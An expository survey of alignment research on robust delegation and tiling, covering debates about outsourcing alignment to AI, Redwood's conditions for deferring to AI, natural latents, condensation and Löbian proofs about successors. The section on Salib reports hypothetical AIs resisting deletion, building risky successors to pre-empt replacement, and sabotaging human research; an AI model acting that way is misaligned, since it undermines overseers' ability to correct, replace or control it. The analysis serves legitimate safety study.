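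This is a good reply when a pattern of reasoning is tested often. But an agent may hand over to a much smarter successor only a few times, and after a bad handover it may be unable to use what it learned.

Good decisions also depend on more than accurate predictions. In Transparent Newcomb, a predictor fills the large box only for agents that would leave the small one behind. An agent that takes both boxes and an agent that takes only the large one can agree completely about what the predictor will do and still choose differently. Improving either agent's predictions wouldn't necessarily change its choice, so a mistake about how to decide could last longer than a mistake about arithmetic.

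### Open questions about reasoning

The third argument is that studying self-improvement helps researchers understand reasoning under logical uncertainty in general. Christiano mostly agreed, but said this didn't seem to be why MIRI was studying it. But it was at least one of MIRI's reasons. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that studying successors might seem premature before anyone had a general theory of logical uncertainty, but they thought the work could help show what such a theory had to handle.

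Christiano thought an agent should treat its own judgements roughly as it treats those of wise colleagues, as evidence that is often strong but that new considerations can overturn. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 49 per cent to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 per cent", and then learns that it has done so. If it had to stand by its earlier judgements whatever it learned later, it could not revise that number. On Christiano's view, the fact that it gave 49 per cent is new evidence that the sentence was true, so the agent changes its mind.

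This leaves open how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and what it then knows. Christiano thought these were good questions, but he expected people to approach them with quite different techniques from the ones MIRI used to license successors. Demski's later, probabilistic work on trust between learning systems moved somewhat toward Christiano's view, although Demski hasn't left the question to AI.

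### The first handover

Christiano's argument starts with an agent that shares our values, but building one is already a successful delegation. If the first agent has different values, its good judgement about successors doesn't help us, because it will choose ones that serve its own goals. People have to be able to trust the first AI before it has given them a theory of trust, so handing the problem to an AI can't be the whole solution.

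Christiano was aware of this. He wanted to work on other parts of the AI safety problem, including how to get an agent that shares our values in the first place. He would put off only one part of robust delegation, the tiling problem of how an agent can trust its own later versions. The circularity defeats only a plan that leaves both the first handover and the later ones to AI.

The first handover, from people to an AI, is in some ways easier than the general problem. The AI needs only about human ability, and people can test it, restrict what it does and check much of its work. They need good grounds for trusting that one system, not a theorem about every system that might follow. The first handover is harder in another way, because people first have to get their goals into the machine.

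Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 50 per cent chance of building a trustworthy first agent, and that such an agent has a 90 per cent chance of handling all the later handovers. The chance that everything goes well is then 45 per cent. A perfect theory of the later handovers would raise it to 50 per cent, while increasing the chance of a trustworthy first agent to 60 per cent would raise it to 54 per cent. Work on making the first agent trustworthy therefore does more good, as long as such an agent would probably manage the rest. But Demski hopes that the theory of tiling will also help people decide when to trust an AI system, in which case work on tiling would raise both probabilities.

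### The ignorant client

People could fail to get what they need even from a well-meaning AI. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) began with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thought people who asked an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position.

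Wentworth imagined someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't computing how to deceive anyone. The boss concludes that they can trust the answer. But the model never assessed whether the plan was good, so the lack of deception doesn't show that the answer is right. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

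Clients also have trouble choosing experts. Just as someone with no taste can't reliably hire a good designer, someone who can't recognise good alignment research can't reliably train an AI to produce it. Trial and error doesn't help if they also fail to notice that the result is bad, because they have no reason to try again.

Better interfaces might prevent some of these mistakes. Aircraft engineers once stopped pilots from pulling the wrong lever by attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But whoever designs the interface has to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore mainly advised people who hope to leave alignment to AI to learn more about it themselves, especially its difficult parts. They don't need to become full experts first, because a client who knows somewhat more usually gets better results.

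A commenter on the essay objected that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the commenter argued, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and open debate in general wouldn't work. The commenter added that an AI could learn to explain its answers. But the commenter also thought that because people are beginners at alignment research, they can't easily test whether an AI that explains familiar subjects well will explain that research well too. The commenter also feared that a reckless company would ask its AI for advice and then go ahead with a reckless plan.

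Other defenders of outsourcing point out that most office work is done for people who couldn't do it themselves. They add that if humans can't recognise good alignment research, they can't succeed by doing it themselves either. That is fair, but Wentworth's advice still holds, because people can check research better when they understand the subject better, and they can improve their understanding by working on it before capable AI is available.

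How easy it is to check an AI's alignment research depends on the kind of work. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* gives the example of a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance. Many people who followed it couldn't tell who was right. An AI's research might similarly make reasonable points on every page, with no way to tell whether they are correct. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives more reason for hope about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. AI could do that part first, and the results could help people automate the conceptual part.

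Robust delegation has parts on both sides of this line. A computer can check a proof that some property tiles, but it can't check whether that is the property people should want an AI to have. That question looks much more like the 2021 debate.

Companies have commercial reasons to get better at judging AI's work, because difficulty judging it also slows automation in other fields. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats this as somewhat reassuring, but warns that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment research. The wider automation of science may also come too late, after AI progress has used up much of the time for alignment research.

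### When deferring could go well

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes the conditions under which fully deferring to AI systems might work. This means letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with other dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood expects people to find it increasingly hard to compete without deferring, but says that doing so in a rush poses huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

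Redwood would hand safety research and strategy over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate that work, because more capable systems would be harder to align. Systems no smarter than top human experts might still run more than thirty times as fast as people. They would have to do good work on confusing, almost philosophical questions whose answers nobody can easily check. People could defer to them on some tasks while keeping control of others.

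Redwood hopes for what it calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI systems needn't be perfectly aligned or wise, provided they are good enough to make the next generation better, which then improves the one after that. This requires more than tiling, where a property only has to survive each handover. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on which side of a threshold the process starts, and nobody knows where that threshold is for AI systems. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but acknowledges that getting into it may be very hard.

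Staying in the basin also takes extra work, which Redwood measures as a "tax" relative to the work of making systems more capable. This extra work might be negligible, or it might be ten times the work on capability. In the tenfold case, a developer would have one eleventh of its effort left for capability, and an equally large rival that skipped the extra work could put eleven times as much effort into capability. The trusted systems would then need a lead over their rivals, or some way to slow them down.

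Redwood tentatively guesses that, given a good start, the systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead. If that is about right, it supports Christiano, since most of the danger would then lie in the first handover. But Redwood mostly assumes that the first systems aren't secretly working against people, and it says that avoiding systems that are is a large part of the difficulty.

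### Would AI want a successor?

AI systems might refuse to build successors at all. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the standard reasons for people to fear AI to an AI deciding whether to improve itself.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips wants to build a better successor. If it copies its own objective into the new system, and that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, it has created a stronger competitor for the same metal. It could give both systems a shared objective, or retrain itself instead, but it might still end up with a successor that wants something else, because training rewards a system for results and doesn't directly determine what the system comes to value. For example, the first AI may have earned its rewards by bending wire and come to value bending, while its successor may discover that casting clips is faster and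 come to value casting. The successor would then be an improvement by the original objective but a failure by the first AI's own standard, because it doesn't value bending.

Salib cites an experiment that rewarded an AI only for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the experimenters moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before it opened the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless. It had learned to value collecting keys. An AI with goals learned this way couldn't simply copy them into its successor, because nobody knows how to find them among billions of parameters.

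Salib expects an AI to become able to see this danger first, then to improve itself, and only then to align the improved version, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI with the first two abilities but not the third would choose not to improve itself further. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment first. If alignment is easier than self-improvement, AIs could improve themselves safely, but people would presumably be close to solving alignment too.

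Competition might push AIs to improve themselves anyway, as it pushes human developers. Salib thinks AIs could resist this pressure better than people can, because there would be only a few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might even sabotage human research to keep people from building something that threatened all the AIs.

Christiano and Salib both expect a capable AI to judge its possible successors well. Christiano concludes that it will handle succession correctly, while Salib concludes that it will usually decide against having a successor. Both can be right, because refusing is sometimes the correct decision. But if careful systems hold back, careless ones may get ahead of them, which is Christiano's second fear.

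Critics reply that an AI can improve in ways that hardly threaten its goals. It could get faster processors, build narrow tools, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib concedes that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, though the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people could notice. He is more worried about copies. If a copy wants, for example, to bend as much metal as possible itself, it would be a rival to the original and have a reason to resist deletion.

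Another objection is that the fear would restrain the wrong systems. An AI that cared about everything people care about would have to be more cautious than one with a simple goal, which might be easier to check for in a successor. This isn't certain, because a simple goal can be as hard to find in a trained network as a complicated one.

The threat of replacement also gives an AI more reason to build a risky successor. Salib himself observes that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. Suppose an AI expects people to replace it soon, and thinks the replacement has a 10 per cent chance of serving its goals. Building its own successor with a 50 per cent chance would be very risky, but still the better choice.

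Salib also accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, or use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to do it. When he wrote, GPT-4 didn't seem very good at machine learning research, but AI systems have since begun to do some of it. As long as people decide which systems to build, they can go ahead even if an AI is reluctant. And even if Salib is right, the reluctant AI faces the problem of robust delegation only for its own goals, and people still have to make sure that it serves theirs.

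### Keeping part of the algorithm fixed

Designers might instead try to prevent full self-improvement from the start. The commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* who preferred a partly fixed learning algorithm wanted a "fixed meta level", meaning that the system could become very capable through what it learned, but part of the way it learned would never change. Current deep learning is roughly like this, since engineers write the training procedure and the procedure adjusts the network. The commenter wanted to align an AI just capable enough for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would make the world much safer, rather than one that would rewrite itself all the way to superintelligence. They hoped to avoid the added difficulty of the Löbian obstacle this way.

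Demski was more optimistic about finding designs and safety standards that researchers could agree on and that might reach commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. He also asked how anyone would become confident that such a system wouldn't fully improve itself. The commenter suggested looking for arguments about what the system would converge to as it learned. Such guarantees might be easier to give for systems that don't fully improve themselves, so finding one would be some evidence that the system wouldn't.

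Demski replied that this wasn't enough, because an interesting system would take too long to converge, and designers who didn't know its algorithm still couldn't rule out inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. The commenter answered that good enough guarantees about the whole system would mean any misaligned part was too limited and contained to improve itself. But they thought keeping such inner parts aligned was very hard, and doubted that people could work out the right training methods within two decades.

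A system that can write software could also get around a fixed training procedure by writing a separate AI that learns by a different one. To prevent that, engineers would have to keep the system contained however capable it became, or build one that would choose not to write such an AI, which is the tiling problem again.

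## Whether a theory without self-reference would carry over

Wentworth's plan helps with delegation only if a theory of ordinary maps still works when the map is part of what it describes. A street map can leave out the person who drew it, but an agent that plans its own improvement has to include itself in its map. Wentworth expected the rules for judging such a map to follow naturally from the rules for judging a street map. Demski thought self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is, in which case a theorist who leaves self-reference for later may have to start again.

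Wentworth noted in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that a map can contain itself without growing forever if it holds a pointer to itself, much as a web page can link to its own address. Self-reference becomes a problem when someone acts on a prediction and changes what was predicted.

### Scoring a map that changes its territory

Demski first observed that much of a map's value comes from its effects on the territory, and that people who ignore these effects could bring about a catastrophe by predicting it. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a sound bank will fail, and the bank fails because depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the newspaper had forecast survival, the bank would have survived. Either forecast would have been accurate, so a rule that rewards only accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer one over the other. Demski didn't think this point mattered much to Wentworth's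 argument.

More importantly, he doubted that the scoring rule for ordinary beliefs could simply carry over, because self-reference creates problems like wireheading. He cited the philosopher Hilary Greaves's paper *Epistemic Decision Theory*, which explores the issue.

A traffic map shows how this can happen. Suppose the map gives the chance that each of eleven roads is blocked, and its penalty for each road is the squared difference between that chance and the truth (1 for blocked, 0 for clear). One road is a bridge, which the mapmaker can see is clear. The other ten are side streets, each with an even chance of being blocked by traffic. An honest mapmaker gives the bridge 0 and each side street 0.5, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If the mapmaker instead falsely gives the bridge 1, everyone stays at home, all the side streets are clear, and the map correctly gives each of them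 0. The total penalty is then 1, all of it for the bridge, which is lower than the honest map's 2.5.

If the map had no effect on the traffic, the same rule would never reward a lie, because the expected penalty is lowest when the mapmaker gives the probabilities he believes. Wentworth could reply that we should score the map against the roads as they would have been if nobody had seen it. But then his theory has to define what would have happened otherwise, which is one of the harder things he wants it to do. Drivers also want to know what the roads will be like when everyone else has seen the map.

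### What kind of thing a belief is

Demski's main worry was about the "kind of thing" a theory of belief should score. For ordinary maps, we can reasonably treat statements as basically true or false, with some allowance for fuzziness, but self-reference puts this in doubt. If the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't true, then it is. Some logicians respond by giving up the rule that every statement is either true or not true, and Demski thought embedded agents might need something equally drastic.

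Probability seems to offer a less drastic solution. Suppose a troll is deciding whether to close a road, and can ask a reflective oracle, "Is the chance that I will close the road above 50 per cent?" He closes the road if the answer is no and leaves it open if the answer is yes. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the troll would never close the road if the answer were always yes and would always close it if the answer were always no. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the chance is exactly 50 per cent. If it answers yes half the time, the troll closes the road half the time, so the chance is exactly 50 per cent and the random answer is allowed.

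Someone who hasn't heard whether the council closed a road last night might also put the chance at 50 per cent, but they could find out with a phone call. More information wouldn't help the oracle with the troll, because he falsifies any definite answer it gives him. Demski suspected that probability from ignorance and probability from paradox might be fundamentally different. If so, a theory that started with ordinary maps would have a single notion of probability where it needed two. He thought the same argument might apply to what abstraction is.

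He thought Wentworth, or anyone else studying only maps without self-reference, might still find the right notion if they paid very close attention to what felt wrong. But many tempting simplifications work for such maps, and a theorist who expects self-reference knows to be suspicious of them.

Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about, but he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought the missing piece was an interpretation of probability that covered both ignorance and a game player's deliberate randomising. He wanted it to avoid defining probability as a frequency in endless trials or treating agents with beliefs as a basic ingredient of the world. He couldn't use reflective oracles, since he wanted the whole theory to be computable, and Demski also considered them basically unrealistic. Wentworth proposed to start from the match between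 map and territory, but he granted that the right interpretation might involve more than that.

### Two theories that began elsewhere

Demski gave two examples of self-reference working out well after people had studied something else, and said research on abstraction could go the same way.

One was logical induction, whose designers wanted a way to price mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against the prices. The method they found also produces sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, including a form of trust in its later ones, although they hadn't required this separately.

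The other was the philosopher Hartry Field's work on the sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, but someone who keeps applying this rule will eventually call a single grain a heap. According to Demski, Field developed a logic of vagueness to deal with the paradox and ended up with a theory of truth that also handled sentences about their own truth.

Field's route looks encouraging for Wentworth, because vagueness is close to what Wentworth studies. One of his examples of an abstraction is "tennis", which has borderline cases. A theorist who started with such cases and arrived at self-reference would have done roughly what Wentworth hopes to do.

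But both theories also required giving up standard assumptions. Logical induction drops the usual Bayesian rules, since its probabilities at any one moment can be inconsistent with each other. Field gave up classical logic and, in Demski's view, ordinary intuitions about maps and territories. So the examples support both Wentworth's claim that a theorist can get to self-reference by starting elsewhere and Demski's warning about what the theorist may have to abandon. Logical induction isn't a clean test, though, because it came out of MIRI, where people had been thinking about self-reference for years and may well have known which assumptions to avoid.

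### Forgetting the sum of two dice

Wentworth's own small piece of evidence involved someone who rolls two dice, looks at them, and then wants to forget everything about their sum while remembering as much as possible about the roll. Anyone who reads the resulting memory should give each possible sum the same odds as before the roll.

Remembering the difference between the dice fails because some differences reveal the sum. If the difference is 5, the dice must show 6 and 1, so the sum is 7.

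Another commenter found a method that works. Keep the true pair, add one random pair for each of the ten other possible sums, and don't mark which pair is real. If the dice came up 2 and 6, the memory might be:

(1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (4,1), (3,3), (5,2), (2,6), (6,3), (4,6), (5,6), (6,6)

Wentworth said this matched his own answer and was more elegant, but added that each pair needs a weight equal to the prior probability of its sum. So (1,1) gets 1/36, (2,6) gets 5/36 and (5,2) gets 6/36. The odds for the sum are then the same as they were before the roll.

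There are 36 equally likely rolls, so someone who remembers the roll exactly has $\log_2 36 \approx 5.17$ bits of information. Someone who has only the list doesn't know which of the eleven pairs is real. That uncertainty equals the uncertainty about the sum, about 3.27 bits, so the list keeps 5.17 − 3.27 = 1.90 bits. No other method can keep more. Someone who already knows the sum has, on average, only 1.90 bits left to learn about the roll, and the list supplies all of them because it contains just one pair for each sum.

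Demski said he didn't yet see why randomising helped. It helps because only one roll adds up to 2, so a rule with no randomness would always leave the same memory after a sum of 2. For that memory to reveal nothing about the sum, the rule would have to leave it just as often after every other sum, which means every time. The memory would then hold no information about the dice.

This example has no troll, and no belief affects the dice, yet the best way to throw away information is still for the agent to randomise its own beliefs. Wentworth took this as a sign that a theory of abstraction, which is a theory of throwing away information, would lead to the key pieces before anyone introduced self-reference.

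The example shows that a need to randomise can arise without self-reference, but not that the two kinds of randomness are the same. The extra pairs hide a fact from whoever reads the memory, and that fact stays the same whatever the memory contains, whereas in the troll case the answer changes the fact. The example is also an odd case of abstraction. Agents usually drop information because they lack room for it, but this agent writes down eleven pairs where one would have done.

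### Natural latents

Wentworth's theory of ordinary maps is now partly built, so we can look at how much of it would carry over. Its main piece is the natural latent, which he and David Lorell had worked out in an early form by the end of 2023. A latent variable is something an agent infers rather than observes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who have learned to make the same predictions about an environment but may use different concepts, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are functions of the other's, so that anyone who knew the other agent's could work them out.

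If a die with an unknown bias is rolled in two batches of a thousand, the bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, at least approximately. The first is mediation: for someone who knows the bias, neither batch provides more information about the other. The second is redundancy: someone can work out the bias from either batch alone, since a thousand rolls usually give the frequency of sixes to within a percentage point or so. The result of the first roll fails redundancy because nobody can work it out from the second batch.

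Suppose Alice's variable *A* satisfies mediation and Bob's variable *B* satisfies redundancy. Bob could calculate the same value of *B* from either batch. Given *A*, the two batches are independent, and so are his two calculations. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so *A* determines *B*. If both variables meet both conditions, each can be translated into the other.

Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly. Writing $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the two batches, the standard rules of information theory give

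$$H(B \mid A) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid A) + H(B \mid X_1) + H(B \mid X_2)$$

The left side measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who knows *A* is about *B*. The right side contains the information that the batches still share given *A*, and the uncertainty about *B* that remains after seeing each batch. If each of these is 0.1 bits, the translation leaves at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty. This tolerance for error matters because approximation had been the main weakness of Wentworth's earlier mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

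This is progress on one part of delegation. If a goal is about natural latents, people have some reason to expect a successor with a very different mind to have matching concepts. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth gives the example of a gas, whose molecules collide so chaotically that after a short time the only useful information about their motion, even for a superintelligence, is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Human values may not be like the energy of a gas. One commenter suspected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work and would be much less natural for an AI.

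The result is harder to apply to an agent that changes itself. One could treat the agent's old and new selves as Alice and Bob, and ask which of the old self's concepts the new self still has. Wentworth and Lorell ask a similar question about when scientific concepts will survive in a new theory. But their theorems assume that both agents already make the same predictions, and an agent usually changes how it makes maps in order to predict better. The doctor from 1500 who learns modern medicine will predict quite different things about her patients. She could apply the result to the observations on which her old and new maps agree, perhaps fevers and pulses. This might help her decide what she had meant by "healthy", but not whether to trust modern medicine.

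The assumption of shared predictions is also less secure when predictions affect outcomes. Two forecasters with the same evidence about the bank could make different predictions, and each prediction would come true if people acted on it.

Wentworth's list of remaining work includes learning but not self-modification. Natural latents show which information matters at a distance, but not how to represent it or what laws connect one high-level variable with another. Wentworth hopes to find out partly by looking for general laws about how patterns in the world end up inside trained networks. One commenter argued that such laws must account for the path learning takes, because training improves a network through small local steps. If a solution has a thousand parts that are useless until all of them are in place, training will practically never find it. If training can instead assemble the solution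 from chunks of at most fifty parts, each useful on its own, it needs vastly less time. The commenter hadn't worked out the mathematics or tested the claim. But if something like this is true, Wentworth needs a theory of learning to finish his theory of maps, which makes the order he proposed in 2019 less clear-cut.

### Condensation

Demski has more hope for condensation, a similar theory by Sam Eisenstat, which he explained in a review, *Condensation* (Demski, 2025). Compressing data as much as possible often makes it incomprehensible, so that people have to unpack all of it before they can look anything up. Eisenstat asks instead how to organise information so that it is easy to use.

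Demski uses the example of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the clerk's workload is the total amount of text fetched.

Suppose the subjects are fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Each needs ten pages of its own and the same five pages on differential equations. With a separate notebook for each subject, the clerk fetches 15 pages for a question about one subject and 30 for a question about both. With a single notebook, the clerk always fetches 25. With a third notebook just for differential equations, the clerk fetches 15 pages for one subject and 25 for both. This arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks, so the clerk doesn't need to know which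 questions are most common.

A condensation is perfect if the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must roughly correspond, so people who organise the information well can translate between their concepts. The match is looser than for a single natural latent. A fluid mechanics notebook may make no sense without the one on differential equations, so the correspondence is between notebooks taken together with the more general ones they rely on.

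A natural latent is like a simple library, with one notebook that every question shares and a private notebook for each question. Condensation allows many layers of sharing and includes the private details, which Wentworth's theory leaves out. It also lets an agent introduce concepts that it can't define in its old terms, as people sometimes do when they understand something new. This may help an agent that is changing its map.

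According to Demski, Eisenstat also thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming this. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect this disagreement, since it also gives conditions under which there is essentially one correct set of concepts.

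Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. For example, the list might have three questions about two fair coin tosses: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain only two bits. But no two answers share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. The clerk needs three private notebooks of one bit each, a total of three bits for a visitor who asks all three questions.

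The version of the theory that deals with actual text rather than probabilities has another flaw. If a coin lands heads 99.999 per cent of the time, a single toss carries about 0.0002 bits of information on average, but writing down the result takes at least one whole bit. Recording the coin's bias therefore saves nothing when the questions are about single tosses, so the theory gives no reason to have the concept of bias. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) suggests counting some symbols as shorter than others when measuring the length of a text, although Demski wasn't sure how best to do this.

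Condensation leaves out how much computation thinking takes, which is a more serious limit for delegation. Its clerks can follow any instructions perfectly, however long that takes. Demski had made the same complaint about static theories of choice. A commenter on Wentworth's 2019 post had raised the related problem that, in games with hidden information, finding a nearly optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as solving the whole game. An agent may therefore be unable to compute the best abstraction even if the theory defines it.

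*Condensation and Relevance* also points out that condensation and natural latents both assume the agents agree on a few basic variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and then argue that the agents will share more abstract concepts too. A list of such variables can't include some questions about the library itself. Suppose a visitor asks, "Will the clerk's answer to this question be no?" Whether the clerk says yes or no, the answer will be wrong. Condensation assumes that the answers, or at least their probabilities, don't depend on how anyone arranges the notebooks, but the answer to this question depends entirely on what the clerk says. Including it would require changing what counts as a question or an answer, as Demski warned in 2019.

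So neither theory yet covers a map-maker that changes itself. They help somewhat in checking whether a concept has survived a change, but don't give an agent grounds for making the change.

### Objections to the search for a general theory

Some commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought Wentworth was studying abstraction the wrong way. One cited Francis Bacon's advice to move gradually from particular cases, through modest generalisations, to the most general principles. In this commenter's view, Wentworth had jumped from a few examples straight to a theory of everything. The commenter also thought he had lumped together things as different as a particular object and a kind, such as one tree and the concept of a tree, a distinction that students of formal semantics learn at the start.

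Another commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, since many different things go into an economy and probably into a good system of concepts too. This commenter guessed that some ten thousand people had each contributed about as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, but later said it might be closer to a thousand. The commenter who cited Bacon strongly disagreed with the larger figure and rated Wentworth's philosophical work highly.

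These objections are hard to assess because the first critic hadn't followed the research in detail since the middle of 2024, and the second admitted to giving few arguments. General theories sometimes come from simple cases. Shannon's theory of information, for example, applies to both telegraphs and television, although each has many peculiarities. But if the critics are right, researchers who plan to finish the theory of abstraction before turning to delegation may never get to it. The criticism would also count against condensation, so it gives Demski no advantage over Wentworth.

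The second commenter raised a different problem, which does bear on self-reference. Wentworth's preferred plan is to write a chosen goal into an AI system. The commenter asked readers to imagine doing this to a clever person before he spends fifty years alone on an island, so that he works on one hard problem in number theory for much of that time. To have any hope of solving it, he must be free to think about which questions are worth asking. But then he will probably ask why he is working on this problem at all, and an edit that stopped him from asking would likely make him worse at mathematics.

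A third commenter was more optimistic, because people can work out good plans for goals they don't have. An honest person can think through how to rob a bank roughly as well as they can think through anything else, which suggests that planning ability doesn't depend much on the goal. The second commenter accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for fifty years.

People aren't AI systems, and engineers might build a system whose goals are easier to replace. Still, the island example shows how Wentworth's plan could run into self-reference even with a complete theory of ordinary concepts. People could find the right concept and write it into the system correctly, and the system might still discard it after thinking about why it has that goal. Preventing this is the tiling problem, and a better translation of the goal doesn't solve it.

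### Demski's turn to concepts

In January 2026, Demski said that condensation was his main source of hope for definitions of agency and corrigibility that survive a change of concepts. This can look like a concession to Wentworth, because Demski had argued for considering self-reference from the start and was now relying on a theory that leaves it out.

He had never objected to studying abstraction, though, and in 2026 he continued to work on delegation, planning his next tiling theorem without waiting for the theory of concepts to be finished. His interest in condensation doesn't commit him to Wentworth's view that one-shot agency has to come first.

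The January statement is better read as adding a tool to Demski's own programme. It does bring him closer to Wentworth on how a goal can keep its meaning when the map changes. A theory of ordinary maps seems likely to carry over to that question at least in part, and both men now expect it to help. But Demski has so far found nothing in the theory of concepts that helps with whether an agent has good reason to trust the successor that will use the new map.

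## What direct work on delegation has achieved

In 2019 Wentworth predicted that nobody would make significant useful progress on dynamic agency without first understanding single decisions. By then, researchers had been working directly on delegation for six years, and a few have continued, so we can compare his prediction with their results. They have proved theorems about when an agent has no reason to change its later self. But the theorems assume much of what we would like them to explain, and the most complete one leaves out the passage of time, so it isn't obvious whether it supports his prediction or counts against it.

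### Proofs about successors

The results from 2013 to 2015, such as the chain of ever weaker theories and Fallenstein's infinite sequence of sound theories, concern agents that act only on proof. They don't cover probability or learning, and they assume that someone has already written the goal as a formula.

People kept looking for ways round the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's collection of posts *Tiling Agents* includes a 2015 draft on paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returned to a very simple case. A robot counts as good if it takes a chocolate and lets only good successors replace it. It accepts a successor when it finds a proof that the successor is good.

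To prove that this robot is good, a theory has to prove that any successor it can prove good really is good. This must hold even for a successor that refuses the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then prove that the refusing robot is good, which is false. Payor suspects that the problem arises because a proof of fixed length has to guarantee that later proofs of any length are correct. He suggests proving a different kind of claim, about what happens whenever a new successor appears.

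Demski had by then left this approach for probabilistic results. In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, he explained that these seemed strong enough, that their solutions looked much less suspicious, and that maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. He also wanted researchers to check what happens when a theorem's assumptions are only roughly true. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but there he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a related result, Payor's Lemma.

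### Agents that predict themselves

Probability theory lacked the tools that logic has for self-reference, which was a separate problem for probabilistic agents. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein supplied such tools with reflective oracles. An agent can query a reflective oracle about the output of any program, including programs that also query the oracle. Since the agent is one of these programs, it can have hypotheses about itself and about other agents like it.

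Reflective oracles put Bayesian agents inside the worlds they reason about, but they make trust too easy. An agent that wants to know whether its later self will press a button can ask the oracle and get the answer in advance. Demski compares this to prophecy. Someone who could look up Deep Blue's moves in advance wouldn't need to trust it. A tiling theorem for these agents would therefore leave out Vingean reflection. It would also apply only to agents that nobody could build, since our universe doesn't seem to allow this kind of computation.

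### A learner that trusts its later beliefs

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities without needing to know the results of unfinished calculations in advance. It builds on the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them would accept a Dutch book. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor, yet also knows everything that follows from what they both know. Someone who hasn't finished a calculation can lose to that bookmaker. A logical inductor only has to resist bookmakers whose strategies are easy to describe and compute.

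One consequence is that the inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Let $P_n$ be its probabilities on day *n* and $P_m$ its probabilities on some later day. Then for a statement $\varphi$ and a threshold *p*, roughly,

$$P_n(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

with an error that shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose the inductor gave a conjecture only 70 per cent on the supposition that it would later give it more than 90. A trader could buy a bet on the conjecture at the lower price, on that condition, and sell it later at the higher one. If the inductor kept making this kind of mistake, the trader could keep making money, which the method rules out.

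This is Vingean trust, because the inductor doesn't know what its later self will conclude. The result also concerns a system that improves over time, and its proof didn't require a theory of single decisions. To that extent it counts against Wentworth's prediction, although it came three years before he made it. But it covers only beliefs, and an agent can expect its later self to be right about everything and still object to what that self will do.

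Going from trust in beliefs to trust in actions has been difficult. LessWrong's list of posts includes two attempts from 2018, one titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*. Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, but in 2024 Demski called it limited and hoped to improve on it significantly.

### Choosing a whole policy, or one action at a time

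Updateless decision theory was a natural candidate for a tiling theorem, because its agents already act as they would have committed to acting. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem of this kind, so they tried to prove one. In their model, a policy is a table with an action for each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite entries elsewhere in the table and always work. Each has a look-alike with the same effect on the outside world that changes nothing in the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference.

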